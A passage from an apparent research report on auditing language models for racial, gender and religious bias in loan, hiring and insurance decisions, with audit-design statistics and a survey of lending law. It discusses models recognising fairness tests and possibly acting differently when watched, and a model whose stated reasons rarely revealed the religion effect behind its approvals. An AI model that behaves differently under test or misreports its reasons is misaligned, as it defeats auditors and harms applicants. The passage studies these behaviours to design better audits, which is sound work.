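A sentiment audit of Gemma could therefore be misleading. An auditor who saw its labels change with the applicant's name might expect unequal approvals, which did not occur, while one who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't register race. The Chilean surname study similarly found that associations with a group did not match how the group was treated.

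### Ratings, decisions and rankings in newer models

How a model is asked to judge applicants may affect the result as much as who the applicants are. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge appeals for charitable aid. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants. When they ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants. An auditor could therefore find bias for or against minorities in the same models, depending on the format used.

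Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they took 12 invented profiles from the test set in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) and paired each with 40 names that suggested different races and genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. They planned these four comparisons for each field and response format, for a total of 36.

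None of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but one lending result came close. Black applicants' ratings were 0.045 points higher than White applicants', with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, but the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. Hiring had a similar gap of 0.047, so these models may well rate Black applicants slightly higher. However, when two of the models reasoned before they answered, their hiring gap shrank from 0.075 to 0.009.

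The researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to find out how small a gap their analysis could detect. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but both intervals included zero. The method can therefore detect fairly large disparities but may miss ones as small as Lukk found.

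Vohra and Ravikiran set tighter limits with equivalence tests, using Lukk's two effects as the margins. For ratings, they ruled out an effect of 0.09 points in all three fields. For rankings, they ruled out a penalty of 0.067 positions only in hiring, where the models had ranked another 12,000 applications and the bound fell to 0.052. In lending, the ranking test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions, about twice the margin, so a ranking penalty of the size Lukk found remains possible. The yes-or-no loan decisions showed no significant gap.

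An applicant's place in the list had at least as large an estimated effect as race or gender. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too uncertain to show which effect is actually larger. If an audit always listed the White applicant first, this advantage could look like racial bias, so the researchers put each group in each position equally often.

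Models might also behave differently when they recognise a test. In some ranking prompts, the four applications were identical except for the names, and the models gave all four applicants the same rank every time. In a separate session, the researchers showed the models such a prompt and asked what it was for. In 89% of their open-ended answers, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias.

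Lukk found something similar when models divided $10,000 among several claimants. The typical model split the money equally every time when the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, but the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 when the appeals also described different situations.

A control by Vohra and Ravikiran gives reason to doubt that these results show models hiding their preferences when they notice a test. The models also ranked all four applicants equally when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they were just as likely to call those prompts fairness tests. They may rank equal applications equally simply because that is the right answer. Lukk's larger gaps are also hard to interpret because they are averages of absolute differences, which random variation can raise even when no group does consistently better.

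Recognition is also hard to measure. When the applications differed in quality as well as in names, the models chose "fairness test" from a list of possible purposes 70% of the time, but they also chose it 74% of the time for similar prompts with no demographic contrast. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias in only 2% of the cases with a hidden contrast, so the list seems to have suggested the answer. For single applications, no model mentioned fairness in its own words. Recognition may therefore be a smaller problem for sentiment audits, which usually present one text at a time.

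The estimated loan ratings from these five models lean slightly in favor of Black applicants. If an auditor had found that one of the models labels news about Black executives more negatively, the auditor would have had reason to predict lower ratings for Black applicants.

### Why the results differ

The three lending studies used different models, cues and formats, so simply comparing their results can't establish which difference matters most. The age of the models probably plays a part. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of matched resumes each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with White names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, and seven of those results held after correction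 for multiple testing. The researchers suspect that developers' training against bias caused the change, but they tested only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about other models of that generation.

Age can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently in different studies. Cook and Kazinnik asked it for interest rates, Tripathy and Buckmann for mortgage approvals, and Gao and colleagues for interview decisions:

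| Decision | Racial cue | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage interest rate | Stated race | Black applicants paid 0.05 points more |
| Mortgage approval | Name | No significant gap |
| Phone interview | Name | Black applicants succeeded 3.01 percentage points more often |

The differences must come from the task, the cue, the wording or chance. The task's answer format probably matters because an interest rate can change by a small amount, while a yes-or-no answer changes only when the model crosses a threshold. The cue may matter because a statement of someone's race is more explicit than a name. In Cook and Kazinnik's full applications, the gaps were smaller in all five models when the application named a university instead of stating the applicant's race.

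Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, also found an effect with an explicit cue. They gave seven models 2,500 invented loan applications, some with an added sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise matched applicants. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, so reading its explanations usually would not have revealed the effect. In one pair of applications, it called a debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and decided in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

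Even a careful audit can create a gap by accident. In a side test by Vohra and Ravikiran, Black names seemed to lower hiring ratings by 0.32 points, but the test schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect was −0.01 points. Morla and colleagues note that even when a model treats six groups alike, the gap between the groups with the best and worst results is about 2.25 times the gap between two repeated runs. An auditor who compares these two gaps directly will mistake random variation for discrimination.

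Two models have been tested for both emotional tone and hiring decisions, which allows a rough comparison. AlDahoul and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 generally gave Black roles more negative emotions than White roles. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini had no significant racial gap, and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black names by 0.70 percentage points. Predicting worse treatment from the more negative emotions would therefore have been wrong for both models, though the two tasks differ too much to settle whether tone predicts decisions.

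### Insurance claims and group-linked fields

Results can also depend on which details a prompt includes. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six models 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, each with a photograph of the vehicle. They varied the claimant's gender and whether the prompt included a name and a description of the accident. They found nine significant gaps after correction in 133,248 evaluations. Seven came from the 2024 model GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude models had none.

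Only one of the nine gaps was between men and women. GPT-4o awarded men $128 more when the prompt included a name but no description. The other eight involved claimants who were listed as non-binary or had no gender specified. For example, GPT-4o awarded claimants of unspecified gender up to $288 more than women, but only when the prompt included a name. Those claimants were always called Taylor and the women were always called Mary, so the model may have reacted to the names rather than to gender. A sentiment audit that changed only "he" to "she" would have left out the categories where most of these gaps appeared.

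Swapping the name or gender in a file leaves other details that differ between groups unchanged. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied how four models used such details when they had to choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. The task was not about lending, but loan files often contain similar fields, such as income bands and credit tiers.

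The simulation let the researchers control how well each field predicted a patient's risk. They showed the models 80 patients with known risk scores, then changed a new patient's group-linked fields to the values that patient would have had in the other group. Even when those fields didn't predict risk, the change shifted the models' probability of choosing the patient by 21 to 29 percentage points. For a simple statistical model fitted to the same 80 examples, the average shift was zero.

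When the fields did predict risk, the statistical model's response rose to as much as 23 points, but the language models' responses barely changed. DeepSeek's response was 24 points when the fields were useless and 21 when they were most informative. Only the response to useless fields was clearly a mistake, but an audit that counted changed decisions would treat the two cases alike.

Part of the problem was how the fields were labelled. Labels from "level 1" to "level 4" influenced the models more than arbitrary two-letter codes carrying the same information, although in DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. The models seem to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need even when the level predicted nothing.

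If a lending model treats income bands or credit tiers in the same way, it could disadvantage a group whose members tend to be in the lower ones more than those fields' value in predicting repayment would justify. This could happen even if swapping "he" and "she" never changed the model's sentiment label and swapping names never changed its loan decision.

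## How should an audit that uses sentiment be designed, and what may it claim?

Suppose a bank wants a general LLM to read loan files and recommend which loans to approve. An audit of that model has to start from the loan decision and use sentiment to help explain the result.

### The steps in order

1. Name the decision and the harm. The decision is whether to approve a loan, and the harm would be refusing a woman whom the bank would have approved as a man. Dev and colleagues call unequal shares of a resource an allocational harm, and distinguish it from a quality-of-service harm, where a system works less well for one group. A sentiment test can directly measure whether a complaint sorter misreads women's letters, but it gives only indirect evidence about loans.
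2. Say which sense of perception is at issue. The bank cares about treatment. "The model's view of women" could also mean encoding or association, which need different tests.
3. Fix the margin for "no meaningful effect" before anyone sees results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them.
4. Choose the swaps and have people check them. The sentences should come from loan files, and reviewers who haven't seen the model's labels should judge whether both versions deserve the same one. A few bad pairs can ruin an audit with low flip rates. FinBERT changed its label in 0.69% of gender pairs in the five-model audit, so if just 1% of those pairs had changed the news itself, they could account for every flip. Two people could read all 730 or so flipped pairs in a few days, mixed with as many unflipped ones to keep the reviewers from guessing which are which.
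5. Name the target in the prompt, by asking for the sentiment towards the applicant and not just the sentiment of the note.
6. Add placebo swaps of the same size to the same sentences, to measure how often the answers change anyway.
7. Report signed differences and score shifts as well as flip rates, which show neither. Gender, race and disability need separate results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an overall score missed a change in a model's behaviour that was concentrated in a few areas.
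8. Add an arm that asks for the decision. In separate sessions, the model gets full applications, in matched versions, and recommends approval or refusal. If the bank can afford only one arm, it should choose this one.

### Checking the method before using it

Kaplan recommends two checks for audits of language models. The first is a null test, in which the auditor compares two runs of the same model on the same texts. The results should show no difference beyond noise. For the second, the auditor can include pairs that really do differ, such as a "reliable" and an "unreliable" applicant. If the sentiment towards the applicant hardly changes, the prompt isn't measuring what the auditor wants.

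An audit needs more than a null test, because a model can give stable answers that depend on the layout of the question. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested twelve models, many of them built to choose from a fixed list instead of generating text. Rerunning questions about social groups in a different sequence changed 0.52% of the answers. Swapping the first two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of them, depending on the model and the topic.

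Hadj Kacem and colleagues always listed the labels as negative, positive, neutral. Both texts in a pair had the same list, so the order alone couldn't make their labels differ. But a model with a strong bias toward the first option will seldom label the two texts differently, so it will look fair. An auditor can run each text with the labels in all six orders and average the probabilities, and should also report how much the results vary between orders.

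The probabilities can also reveal a lean that a model's chosen answer hides. Jev, a commercial model that some firms already use to score job candidates, chose neither group in 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, so its official bias scores were close to zero. But when one question asked who speaks proper English, it gave 64% to "can't be determined", 36% to the judge and 0% to the line cook. In a sentiment test, a "neutral" label can hide the same kind of lean.

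The auditor also has to test the model with the same settings the bank uses. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked no worse than after training on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that the ordinary version of this model also showed more age stereotyping with reasoning off, though both scores were low (7.7 out of 100, against 1.5 with reasoning on). If the bank later turns reasoning off to save money, the model will need a new audit.

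### Choosing the margin

The margin should be based on how much harm a gap in scores would cause. Suppose the model scores each applicant, the scores follow a bell curve, and the bank refuses the lowest-scoring 10% of men. If the bank will tolerate at most 50 additional refusals per 10,000 equally qualified women, it can refuse up to 10.5% of them. Their average score can then be at most 0.028 standard deviations below the men's. The margin of 0.10 in the Chilean surname study is more than three times the largest margin this bank could use.

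An equivalence test shows whether the gap lies within the margin. Suppose changing the gender moves individual scores up or down by varying amounts, with a standard deviation one fifth as large as the spread between applicants. If the true average gap is zero, the number of applicants the bank needs for an 80% chance of passing the test at the usual 5% level is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.2 / 0.028)² ≈ 440

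Yes-or-no answers contain less information, so an audit that uses them needs more applicants. Even with 1,500 matched pairs, the study of Gemma 3's mortgage approvals couldn't rule out a racial gap of half a percentage point.

CFA Institute also advises investment firms to document the thresholds they accept, and to retest when models, tools or data change. A margin is partly a judgement about fairness, so someone responsible for the lending should approve it as well as the statistician.

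### How many pairs does a flip rate need?

Suppose demographic swaps change 3.5% of a model's labels and placebo swaps change 3.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs in each arm, where p₁ and p₂ are the two flip rates. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here the result is

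n = 7.85 × (0.0338 + 0.0291) / 0.005² ≈ 19,700

so the auditor needs about 39,400 pairs in total, if all the pairs are independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind.

The number falls quickly as the gap grows:

| Demographic flip rate | Placebo flip rate | Pairs in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3.0% | 19,700 |
| 4.0% | 3.0% | 5,300 |
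| 6.0% | 3.0% | 750 |

FinMA changed 3.99% of its labels after single demographic swaps. A few hundred placebo pairs would probably have shown whether its placebo rate was near 0.5% or near 3.5%. If it was near 3.5%, the auditor would need about 23,600 pairs in each arm to distinguish it from the 3.99% rate for demographic swaps.

If the auditor tests three attributes and divides the 5% significance level by three to correct for multiple testing, the main example needs about 26,300 pairs in each arm for each attribute, up from 19,700. An equivalence test to show that the two rates differ by less than half a percentage point needs about 19,900 pairs in each arm if both rates are really 3.0%.

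### Why pairs from the same sentence count for less

The five-model audit had 125,161 pairs, but they came from 16,969 sentences, or about 7.4 pairs per sentence. Pairs from one sentence share an original, so they may flip together if the model is nearly undecided about that sentence, in which case they provide less evidence than independent pairs would.

A standard formula measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

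Here m is the number of pairs per sentence, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same sentence. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the number of independent pairs they are worth. With 7.4 pairs per sentence, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | What 125,161 pairs are worth | Pairs needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 125,161 | 19,700 |
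| 0.1 | 1.6 | 76,400 | 32,300 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 43,000 | 57,500 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 16,969 | 146,000 |

The formula assumes that every sentence has the same number of pairs, and the loss is usually larger when the numbers vary. Hadj Kacem and colleagues don't report the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives figures for other tests, but they are only a rough guide because those tests measured correct answers, not flips. In a set of maths questions that each appeared in ten languages, allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. In a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large.

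The simplest correction is to use one pair per sentence. An auditor who wants to keep every pair can resample whole sentences, as both Kaplan and *evalci* do for grouped questions:

1. Draw 16,969 sentences at random from the original 16,969, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the pairs that belong to each drawn sentence, and calculate the difference between the demographic and placebo flip rates.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

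Miller gives a formula that does the same without resampling. It adds a term to the usual variance for each pair of results from the same group, so the standard error grows when results within a group tend to agree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead describes a model in which each group has its own baseline. That model assumes the same correlation in every group, which may be wrong if some sentences are nearly tied and others are clear.

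Grouping can also help the auditor. If each sentence gets one demographic swap and one placebo swap, the comparison takes place within the sentence. Suppose 2.0% of sentences flip under both swaps, 1.5% only under the demographic swap and 1.0% only under the placebo. The flip rates are still 3.5% and 3.0%, but the sentences that flip under both cancel out, and the requirement falls to

n = 7.85 × (0.015 + 0.010 − 0.005²) / 0.005² ≈ 7,800

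sentences. An audit on the scale of the existing one could therefore detect a half-point difference, if it gave some of its effort to placebo swaps instead of making seven demographic pairs from each sentence.

### What each result can support

The claims in this table assume a large enough sample, valid pairs and a comparison with placebo swaps where the test uses swaps.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
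|---|---|---|
| Label flip | The demographic word changes the label on text like this, in a stated direction if the flips lean one way | The model has a low opinion of the group |
| Target-level score | The model reads the same words as less favourable to a person from one group | The model would decide against that person |
| Association probe | The model links the group with certain qualities when a prompt asks in this way | The model uses that link when it has other information |
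| Internal measure | The model's internal states register the group; if changing those states changes the output, the model can use that information | The model thinks badly of the group or treats it worse |
| Decision audit | With this prompt and these applications, the model treats matched people differently, or alike within the margin | The model is fair in other tasks, or to people whose files or writing differ |

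Dev and colleagues suggest asking whether a bias measure can show a complete absence of bias. None of the measures discussed here can. A decision audit comes closest, but only for one use of the model and within the audit's margin. Dev and colleagues also warn that documenting a measure doesn't make it valid and can make it look more valid than it is. For example, a bank could follow every step above and publish its plan, but still have tested sentences that don't resemble its loan files.

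### When is a sentiment test enough?

A sentiment test is enough when the score is the product. A data company that sells tone scores for earnings calls can test whether those scores change with an executive's gender. A bank that sorts complaints by tone can do the same if it also runs the scores through its sorting rule and checks which groups wait longer. Because customers write the complaints, the bank also needs real messages from different groups and a reliable record of what the writers meant.

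The bank with the loan model can use sentiment only as a screen. The value of a screen depends on its error rates, which nobody appears to have measured for loans. If 10% of candidate models made biased loan decisions, and the sentiment test flagged 70% of those models and 30% of the others, it would flag 34 out of 100 models. Only 7 of the 34 would be biased, and the test would miss 3 other biased models. The bank could reasonably test the flagged models first, but it would need to audit a model's loan decisions before rejecting it for bias or approving it.

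The two arms may also disagree. If the decision gap is within the margin and the sentiment score drops for women, the bank could use the model's recommendations but shouldn't show its sentiment scores to loan officers, who might act on them. If the decisions are biased and the sentiment scores aren't, the bank shouldn't use the model for loans.

### What lending law asks

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. The regulation that implements it used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it hurt one group disproportionately without a good enough reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The amended regulation still bars lenders from treating applicants differently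 because of a protected characteristic and from intentionally using neutral criteria as proxies for one. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and that written arguments in a lawsuit against it will run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit from 29 October. Lending policies can still be challenged for their effects in the case of home loans, because the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act.

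The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight among the duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force delay these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help lenders look for errors that word swaps can't reveal.

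A sentiment test on financial news doesn't address what either law regulates, because it involves no applicant and no credit decision. Sentiment testing becomes relevant if the lender's system scores the tone of an applicant's file, since a lower score for "she" would then be evidence of different treatment. If the system instead gives lower scores to letters written in a certain dialect, and the letters contain no word for a demographic group, the amended US rule would apply only if the lender intended that result.
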